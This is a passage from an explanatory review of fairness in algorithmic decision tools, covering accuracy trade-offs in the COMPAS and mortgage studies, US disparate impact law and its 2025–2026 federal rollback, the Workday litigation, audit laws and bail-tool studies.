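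The third set of data matters because the version that does best out of 100 on one test does so partly by luck. The version that the researchers picked had the smallest gap on new data between 30% and 73% of the time with the income data, but less than 2% of the time with the German data. A company acting in good faith can therefore reject a model that later proves fairer.

Anyone proposing an alternative also needs to test it on new data. A rule that memorises past cases can be perfectly accurate on one set of data and show no gap between groups on another, yet be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose judging an alternative by how a reasonable person would expect it to perform in future, and being more sceptical if it is much more complex than the original.

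*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) discusses the objection that a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be slightly better. Finding the best alternative can take an impractical amount of computing, but Laufer and colleagues prove that a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find one close to the best. Companies never have full information, but they can still stop once further searching yields only trivial gains. Outsiders face a bigger obstacle because, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), the straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model or much of its training data.

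### How lenders search

American lenders have done this kind of work for longer than almost anyone. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. Most of those who described searching for a fairer model said they mainly remove one input at a time and retrain. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. Removing inputs one at a time can miss a great deal if other proxies remain.

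Even when the search succeeds, the business side decides whether to use the result, and many firms refuse to give up any performance. One interviewee said modellers would argue that "a .000001 change" in a standard measure of accuracy was meaningful. Others pointed out that the same firms may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. It is hard to justify tolerating losses of that size while rejecting a smaller one that narrows a racial gap.

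Fear of breaking the law also makes the search less effective. Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build models, and some also hide the test results from them. One engineer described being told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another firm gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, in case repeated runs indirectly reveal applicants' race.

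### Does fairness cost accuracy?

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used the COMPAS data from Florida to test how fairness constraints affect accuracy. Requiring equal selection rates reduced accuracy by 31% for Black people and 5% for everyone else. Requiring equal error rates reduced it by 6% for Black people and increased it by 2% for everyone else. They use these results to challenge the view of many researchers that any fairness constraint makes predictions worse and, in criminal justice, leads courts to release more people who go on to commit crimes.

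They argue that such losses in accuracy do not necessarily make a model worse, because arrest records are racially skewed and a model that predicts arrests less well might predict crime better.

Another limitation is that their percentages appear to measure how closely each model matches COMPAS's own ratings, because the main dataset contains COMPAS scores but not later offences. The authors also used follow-up data on who reoffended within two years. The next table is calculated from their counts for 621 Black people and 623 others. It lists each constrained model after the standard model it was compared with.

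| Model | Rated high risk, Black | Rated high risk, others | Correct ratings, Black | Correct ratings, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35% | 13% | 72.6% | 75.8% |
| Equal selection rates | 2% | 1% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| Standard | 48% | 22% | 74.6% | 78.5% |
| Equal error rates | 25% | 10% | 74.2% | 77.5% |

The model with equal selection rates equalized them by rating almost nobody high risk. It identified 12 of the 262 Black people who reoffended, while the standard model identified 155. Rating everyone low risk would have been nearly as accurate as the equal-rates model, with correct ratings for 57.8% of Black people and 71.3% of the others.

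The constraint on error rates barely reduced accuracy. With it, the model missed 71 more Black people who reoffended, but wrongly rated 69 fewer as high risk. These mistakes count equally in overall accuracy, but a court may consider one worse than the other. The error rates also remained unequal on the follow-up data. The model rated 7.5% of Black people who did not reoffend as high risk, compared with 2.7% of others who did not.

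These results support the claim that some fairness constraints reduce accuracy only slightly, but not that fairness can generally be achieved without losing accuracy. Biased arrest data is a good reason to distrust the usual accuracy figures, but it does not show that a constrained model predicts crime better. Nobody can test that without a record of actual offences.

An earlier mortgage study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, which the article summarises, has a similar weakness. A constraint cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points and raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and 15 points for Black applicants. But the model learned from lenders' past decisions, so a "wrong" approval meant that a lender had refused the application, not that the loan went unpaid. The study therefore cannot show how much money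 a lender would lose.

The two sides of this debate often assume different situations. If a tool already makes the best possible use of its data, and the recorded outcome is the one that matters, a constraint that changes its decisions can only add errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument for a single cut-off assumes something close to this. Most real tools fall short of that standard, which is why the random forest in the income experiment could reduce both errors and gaps. Chen, Johansson and Sontag, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, recommend collecting better data, which can also reduce both, instead of constraining the model.

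### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A gap can also close because the tool gets worse for the advantaged group, without anyone in the disadvantaged group gaining. Philosophers call this levelling down. Suppose a screening tool finds 90 of every 100 ill patients in one group and 70 of every 100 in another. If the designer makes the tool miss 20 more of every 100 in the first group, the rates become equal and nobody is better off.

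It happens in practice as well as in theory. Corbett-Davies and Goel's blended risk scores are one example. Meta's correction of advert delivery is another, in the tests where both groups saw less of the advert.

The COMPAS model with equal selection rates is harder to classify. It wrongly rated only 2 Black people as high risk, down from 63, so many defendants would have gained. But potential victims of those who reoffended might have lost, if courts would have used the ratings to prevent those crimes.

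The levelling-down objection applies only to some ways of narrowing gaps. The hospital could instead require the tool to find at least 85 of every 100 ill patients in each group, and accept more false alarms in the second group to meet that requirement. If it has a fixed number of appointments, some patients in the first group may lose their places, but sicker patients in the second group can then have them. An examiner needs each group's error rates before and after the correction to tell whether it helped the second group or only made the tool worse for the first, because the gap alone would look the same in both cases.

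## Challenging a tool under discrimination law

If an organisation keeps using a tool that it knows disadvantages one group, the people it turns down may sue. Few of them will find direct evidence of intent, such as an email in which a manager asks for fewer Black applicants. Challenges to decision tools in the United States therefore rely heavily on disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent. The federal government has been withdrawing its support for such claims since April 2025, but private plaintiffs and some states still bring them.

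### Three steps since Griggs

The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had kept Black workers at a North Carolina plant in its lowest-paid department. Since 1955 it had required a high-school education from anyone it hired into a better department. On the day that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, took effect, it also began to require satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34% of White men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. The company could not show that either requirement measured ability to do the work, and White employees without diplomas were doing it well. The Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

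An applicant first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity. Suppose an employer's tool scores 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants and passes 400 of the White applicants and 280 of the Black applicants to recruiters. The impact ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in groups this large. Proving that the tool caused the gap is harder, because the applicant needs records of people's scores, groups and results, and has to separate the tool's effect from the recruiters' choices and from differences in qualifications. Comparing rejections before and after the employer started using the tool would help. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated, the 1991 law lets the applicant challenge the whole process as one practice, which could matter for a model whose inputs interact in thousands of ways.

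The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. For a tool, the obvious evidence is a study of whether people with high scores do better work. Showing that the tool accurately predicts whom past recruiters chose would not be enough, because the recruiters may have chosen badly. Such a study would also be limited because the employer has performance records only for the people it hired.

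Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Suppose another version of the tool ignores gaps in employment and advances 360 White and 320 Black applicants, the same total as before, which raises the impact ratio to 0.89. If the people it selects do the job just as well, the employer will struggle to defend the original. But an outsider can rarely build and test another version without the employer's model or data.

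Age claims are easier to defend against. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it can keep its tool even if a fairer one exists.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. Agencies have since acted in four main areas.

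| Area | Federal action | Claims that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that receive federal money | Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules, December 2025 | Intentional discrimination under federal law; some state claims |
| Housing | Housing department proposed to repeal its rules, January 2026 | Private suits under the Fair Housing Act; state claims |
| Credit | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from 21 July 2026 | Fair Housing Act suits over mortgages; state claims; other private suits if courts reject the bureau's reading |
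| Employment | Justice Department called the federal hiring guidelines unconstitutional, 9 June 2026 | Private suits under Title VII; state claims |

The December 2025 rule on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act leaves the largest gap. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including many run by hospitals, schools and police forces. In 2001 the Supreme Court stopped private individuals from bringing disparate impact claims under Title VI, as Calkins and Walz explain in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. After that, only agencies could enforce the disparate impact standard, and the Justice Department has now given it up. The Transportation and Education Departments have followed, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*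 (2026) and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims, because the Supreme Court held that it does in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) and an agency cannot overrule the Court. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) has proposed deleting the three-step test it adopted in 2013, which would leave courts to work out their own. In *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, Lehman (2026) expects results to vary more between courts and cases to cost more, which could discourage lawyers from representing poor tenants. HUD had apparently not issued a final rule by early December 2026, but it had already given disparate impact investigations a low priority and withdrawn its 2024 guidance on AI in tenant screening and housing adverts.

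The credit rule goes further. Since 1977, the regulation had stated that Congress intended the *Griggs* test to apply to credit. The new version states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for that test, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A lender still breaks the law if it designs or applies a neutral-looking input as a proxy, intending to disadvantage a group. But intent is hard to prove, and Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that claims will need evidence such as emails. Such evidence will rarely exist when a model learned the proxy by itself.

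The bureau bases this change on the wording of the Act. NCLC replies that congressional reports endorsed the effects test and that regulators and courts accepted it for 50 years. Both arguments have some force. In *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court relied on wording in the housing law that refers to the consequences of an action, and the credit law's main ban on discrimination has no such wording. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so they can reject either the bureau's new interpretation or its old one. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

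### Does the doctrine make employers decide by race?

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to federal agencies, issued an opinion that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) violate the Constitution, the Justice Department announced. The office reasoned that employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, which gave them an incentive to discriminate by race to make the results more equal.

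An employer that narrowly fails the four-fifths rule may need to interview only two more women to pass. The easiest way to do so is to pick two women because they are women, which is direct discrimination. Employers face the same temptation with race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because few minority candidates had scored high enough. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the candidates who did well, because it had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

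Defenders of the doctrine answer that it does not require equal results. An employer can keep a test with unequal results if the test measures ability to do the job, and Title VII states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. Dropping an irrelevant input changes the rule for applicants of every race. In *Ricci*, the Court accepted that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to people of all races before anyone takes it. In *Inclusive Communities*, it said that disparate impact claims help expose prejudice that people hide or do not recognise in themselves.

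The government's argument is therefore strongest against setting a separate cut-off for each race, and much weaker against replacing a poor predictor with a better one. Choosing among equally accurate models by comparing their results for each race falls in between. The employer makes that choice before anyone applies, and the model uses the same rule for everyone, but race influenced the choice. Courts have not settled whether this is lawful.

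It is also unclear how much of the doctrine the opinion rejects. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the opinion as declaring disparate impact liability under Title VII unconstitutional. But the department's announcement lists what a plaintiff must prove, which implies that a narrower version survives. In that version, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that the practice directly caused the disparity and offer an equally effective alternative. The usual three steps require an alternative only if the employer has justified its practice.

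The opinion does not bind courts, and lawyers told Bloomberg Government that it cannot protect employers from private or state claims. Some expect it to be a first step toward asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. In the meantime, it may reduce the evidence available for claims. The EEOC has proposed to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workers, and labour economists said fewer new clients were asking for broad audits of unintended discrimination. A company that stops measuring gaps saves money now but will have little evidence to show a court if someone sues it later.

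States can still enforce their own laws. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. NFHA (2026), the alliance that is challenging the credit rule, reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable.

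### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case concerns software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests no person read the application.

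A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself, so Mobley needs evidence about how the tools treat groups. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance of an offer, then out of a million people who each sent 100 applications, about 380 would get no offers.

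Workday's first defence was that it sells software and employs none of these applicants. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defence in July 2024, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal employment laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that companies delegated to Workday's tools the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Lin gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be held liable as their agent.

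*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains a limit of the ruling with the court's comparison to a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer chose the criterion. Workday's liability therefore depends on what its own AI contributed. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination by Workday, so the case rests mainly on disparate impact.

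In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action open to people aged 40 and over who had applied since September 2020. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats the AI system as a single practice whose effect on older applicants the court can assess for all of them together. The standard of proof at this stage was low, and certification mainly allowed lawyers to notify potential members.

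Two rulings in 2026 broadened the case. In March, Lin held that the age law protects job applicants as well as employees, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have disagreed (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she allowed claims under California law, even for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let plaintiffs argue that employment gaps are a proxy for disability or illness. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools assess only job qualifications.

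The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. On 29 May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's contracts give ownership of the data to the employers. Strydom reports that the court confirmed the refusal in July because the records are in password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely open. The plaintiffs also cannot see Workday's bias tests of its skills-matching tool, which are protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Employers cannot count on seeing such tests either, and may have to run their own.

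Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes how Workday used these gaps in its filings of 10 November. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday wants the court to make them sue separately. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages.

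Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison gives Workday limited support, because people who join a lawsuit over repeated rejections tend to report rejections from both kinds of employer. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success rates at each kind of employer. If the feature caused the harm, the age gap should be wider where it was on. Graduation years could be used to estimate missing ages, but only the employers are free to release the records.

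The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. It will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether to break up the age collective and whether the race, sex, age and disability claims can proceed as class actions.

### Two settlements and a different kind of claim

Companies often settle before a court decides whether their tool discriminates. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent. A landlord rejected her because of a low score from SafeRent, the tenant-screening company. Louis and another renter sued in 2022. They argued that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent while ignoring the voucher, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. In November 2024 a court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million, in which SafeRent did not admit fault. The company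 agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the score.

A score that counted the rent payments guaranteed by a voucher is one example of a less discriminatory alternative. It would probably predict missed rent better and narrow the gap, so the landlord would have little reason to object.

Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's university, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Under such a model, a graduate with a good income could be penalised because others from the same university had defaulted. Earnest agreed to change its practices and test its models. Under the new federal credit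 rule, a regulator would have to show that the lender used university default rates in order to disadvantage a group, but Massachusetts can still rely on its own law.

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, job applicants allege that Eightfold, a hiring software company, gathered information about them without their knowledge and ranked them by their "likelihood of success". They do not have to prove a disparity because they are suing under consumer reporting laws, which were written with credit agencies and background checks in mind. These laws give people the right to know about a report, see it and correct mistakes. If the applicants win, job seekers could learn their scores and what went into them. This information would not prove discrimination, but it would give them some of the evidence that the Workday plaintiffs lack.

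### Duties that apply before anyone sues

Some governments require organisations to check or disclose their tools even if no one has complained. New York City has enforced its audit law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool covered by the law must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish the impact ratios by sex and race, and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. A compliant audit could also miss much of what the Workday plaintiffs allege, because the law does not require figures for age or disability.

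Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller criticised New York City's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

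Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that parts of the law violated free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. In May the state replaced the law. The replacement dropped the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group.

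From 1 January 2027, organisations in Colorado must instead tell people when a tool will materially influence an important decision, such as one about a job, loan, home or public benefit. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the tool's role and offer a meaningful human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The law also excludes fraud prevention, so it may not cover a tool that flags benefit claims for investigation.

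Notice and review can help a person whose file contains a mistake. They do much less to reveal discrimination, because an explanation given to one person cannot show that a tool refuses one group more often than another. Colorado's old law would have required the organisation to look for that pattern itself. The state's existing discrimination laws still apply to decisions that involve a tool, and the new law divides liability between the developer and the user according to fault. Mills reports that employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim since October 2026.

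The EU's AI Act keeps the kind of preventive duties that Colorado dropped. Providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias and design for human oversight. The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Cooley, a law firm, gives a later date of August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The original Act set that date for systems already in use, so some older government tools may have several more years to comply.

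People in Europe can challenge a tool under existing equality law without waiting for the AI Act. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest indirect discrimination, the organisation must show that its practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Privacy law offers another route, as the case against the Dutch SyRI system showed.

The 2026 changes also make it easier to collect the evidence. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The changes extend that permission to other AI systems, but only where the processing is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. Legislators rejected a looser test proposed by the European Commission. Organisations are not required to collect the data under this permission, so they can still choose not to measure a gap, at least until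 the high-risk duties begin.

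## Choosing between the tool, human judgment and neither

A lawful, carefully tested tool can still be the wrong choice. An organisation can instead leave the decision to its staff, follow a simple rule, or change what it does so that it no longer needs to sort people.

Suppose a court wants defendants to attend their hearings, and 150 of every 1,000 would miss a court date if it released everyone. The counts below are also invented.

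| | People jailed | Jailed people who would have attended | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges decide | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| A tool decides | 200 | 120 | 70 |
| Simple rule: jail anyone who has missed two earlier dates | 200 | 130 | 80 |
| Release everyone and send reminders | 0 | 0 | 120 |

A study that compared only the first two rows would favour the tool. Compared with the last row, the tool prevents 50 more missed court dates but jails 200 people, 120 of them needlessly. The court has to decide whether that trade-off is worth it, however accurate the predictions are.

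### What better predictions could gain

The best-known evidence for tools comes from bail hearings in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases to predict what defendants would do if released. They dealt with selective labels partly by using differences in leniency between judges, as Arnold and colleagues later did in the same city.

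Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 20 of the 90 miss court. Stricter judges see a similar mix of defendants but release only 80, of whom 17 miss court. To test the algorithm, researchers can start with the 90 people the lenient judges released and count the ten it rates riskiest as jailed. If seven of those ten missed court, 13 of the remaining 80 did. Using the algorithm would then jail as many people as the stricter judges did, but four fewer would miss court. The comparison uses only people whose behaviour the court observed.

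In one of the study's simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. Violent crime fell too. These figures depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that a court could have both these gains and smaller racial disparities if it limited how many Black and Hispanic defendants the algorithm could jail. Adding the limits only slightly weakened the reduction in crime. Ranking defendants by risk alone would not have achieved both.

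Employers have a similar problem, because they learn only about the applicants they interview. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company. They compared its recruiters with two algorithms that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The standard algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predictions, while the exploring algorithm gave extra credit to applicants whose predictions were more uncertain.

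Suppose both algorithms give two applicants a 20% chance each. The plausible range is 17% to 23% for the one with a familiar background, but 10% to 30% for the one from a college where the company has rarely recruited. The exploring algorithm goes by the top of each range, so it ranks the second applicant higher and uses the result to update its estimates.

| Who selects applicants for interview | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected who would be hired |
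|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard algorithm found more people whom the company would hire, but it more than halved the Black and Hispanic share. The exploring algorithm had a hiring success rate five percentage points lower than the standard one's, but selected nearly six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants. Even after the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from its inputs, it selected more of these applicants than recruiters did.

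The company never interviewed many of the applicants whom the algorithms chose, so the researchers estimated their results from those of similar applicants who were interviewed. These estimates would be too high if recruiters had chosen interviewees partly for promising signs that were missing from the data. However, applicants who were passed by strict recruiters did no better than those passed by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters did not notice such signs.

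A bigger weakness is that the target was the company's own hiring decisions, which may reflect its interviewers' prejudices. The results for job ratings and promotions were in the same direction as the main results, but Li and colleagues had these data for only a small group of employees.

### Are tools easier to repair than people?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the bail study, the hospital study and the first large résumé audit, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He starts from the poor quality of human decisions, and with a co-author describes American criminal justice as "inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions, and disparate in its impacts". Next, an examiner can give a tool the same case twice with one detail changed and see what difference it makes, whereas a recruiter may not know why one applicant seemed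 better than another. Finally, an owner can update a tool everywhere at once. Retraining staff is slower, and there is little evidence that anti-bias training works in real organisations.

This argument assumes that someone is allowed to examine the tool and that its owner wants to correct it. The Workday plaintiffs have not obtained the records they need, and DWP withheld the description of its model's training data. Repairs can also fail, as Amsterdam's did when the city tried Smart Check on new applicants. The argument is much stronger for the hospital tool, because researchers had the data to find the fault and the manufacturer worked with them to correct it.

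### When judges see the score

The bail and hiring studies simulate an organisation that does whatever the algorithm recommends. In practice, courts usually give the score to a judge, who can ignore it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tests whether seeing a tool's recommendations improves judges' decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county's tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without payment. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

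| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Only the tool favoured cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge favoured cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation made the judge slightly more likely to agree with it, but did not make the decisions more accurate. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

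The trial does not refute the New York simulation, because the Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system and a more flexible algorithm might have given better advice. The trial was also small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit. But it tested the kind of tool that courts use. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and could identify only one criminal justice tool in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

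Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review of six pretrial tools that measured how well each one ranked people by risk. The scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools ranked a person who went on to offend or miss court above one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions.

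The Virginia sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac helps to explain why. Judges there responded to the scores but also departed from them, for example when sentencing young defendants, and Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. A simulated gain therefore shows what a court could achieve if its judges pursued the goal set for the algorithm and followed its recommendations. A court that expects its judges to do neither should run a trial of the tool before buying it.

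### The case against predicting people's futures

Some critics object to a whole class of tools, however well an organisation tests them. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and make decisions about that person. Robodebt falls outside this class because it applied fixed rules, and so does PredPol because it made predictions about places rather than individuals.

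"Against Predictive Optimization" examines systems that use predictions about people's futures to make decisions about them. Developers justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but the paper identifies seven flaws that undermine those claims, including poor targets, unequal errors and the difficulty of appealing against a complex model. It looks for each flaw in eight important applications, among them COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, and finds at least partial evidence of it every time. Because the flaws arise from how developers build these systems, the paper concludes that new systems will probably have them too. It therefore argues that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards.

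One flaw of predictive tools is that a correct prediction may not show what to do. Decisions about people usually affect the outcome being predicted, whereas taking an umbrella when rain is forecast doesn't change the weather. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. Their risk was lower because the hospital had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to reduce their care would have removed what was keeping their risk low.

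Another flaw is that people change their behaviour to suit the score. An American proposal would have allocated donated kidneys partly by how long each patient was likely to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed when they were younger would have had a better chance of a transplant. This would have given people with kidney disease a reason not to look after their kidneys. This incentive was one reason the proposal failed.

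Predictions may also be much less accurate than developers promise. The health software company Epic reported ranking scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the tool when a later study found a score of 0.63.

Wang and colleagues also dispute the claim that algorithms are easy to fix. They argue that reducing a statistical gap does not change the conditions that produced it, and that building one definition of fairness into a tool can end a debate about fairness that officials would otherwise have to continue. But they accept that formal systems make discrimination easier to see.

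Defenders can reply that many of these flaws affect people too. Judges also predict badly, and a college that relies on interviews also encourages applicants to perform for them. Much of the researchers' evidence on the eight applications is partial or circumstantial, and they accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm. The argument therefore does not rule out prediction, but it gives a good reason to require the developer to provide the evidence, especially when a government imposes a burden on people who cannot go elsewhere.

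### When a tool only looks neutral

A different objection concerns race. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble described how Google searches for "black girls" had returned pornography, while users treated the results as neutral information. In *Race After Technology* (2019), Ruha Benjamin coined the term "New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce racial inequality but seem more objective than the open discrimination of the past. (Jim Crow was the system of racial segregation in the American South.)

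Both accounts rest on similar premises. Institutions with a history of racial hierarchy produce the data and set the goals, so their tools tend to reproduce that hierarchy. People are less likely to challenge a score than an official's opinion because they trust it more, so a biased tool can do more damage than an official with the same bias. Eubanks makes a related argument about poverty.

The hospital tool fits this account well, since it passed over sicker Black patients even though it didn't use race. But the exploring algorithm increased the share of Black and Hispanic applicants in its simulation, so the pattern is not inevitable. The account gives someone choosing a tool a reason to check for hidden racial effects, but they can't tell from it what the check will find.

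Selbst and colleagues argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that a tool's fairness depends on more than its code, because the tool affects people only through the staff and institutions that use it. The same code can therefore have fair results in one place and unfair results in another, so testing the code alone cannot establish whether its results will be fair. In Kentucky, for example, judges treated the same risk rating differently for Black and White defendants. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment using cases from about 300 American jurisdictions, but Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so a given score greatly overstates the danger there.

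A test of the code can be enough to reject a tool, but not to approve one. For example, nobody had to observe a nurse at work to discover that the hospital tool predicted cost instead of illness.

### Changing the decision

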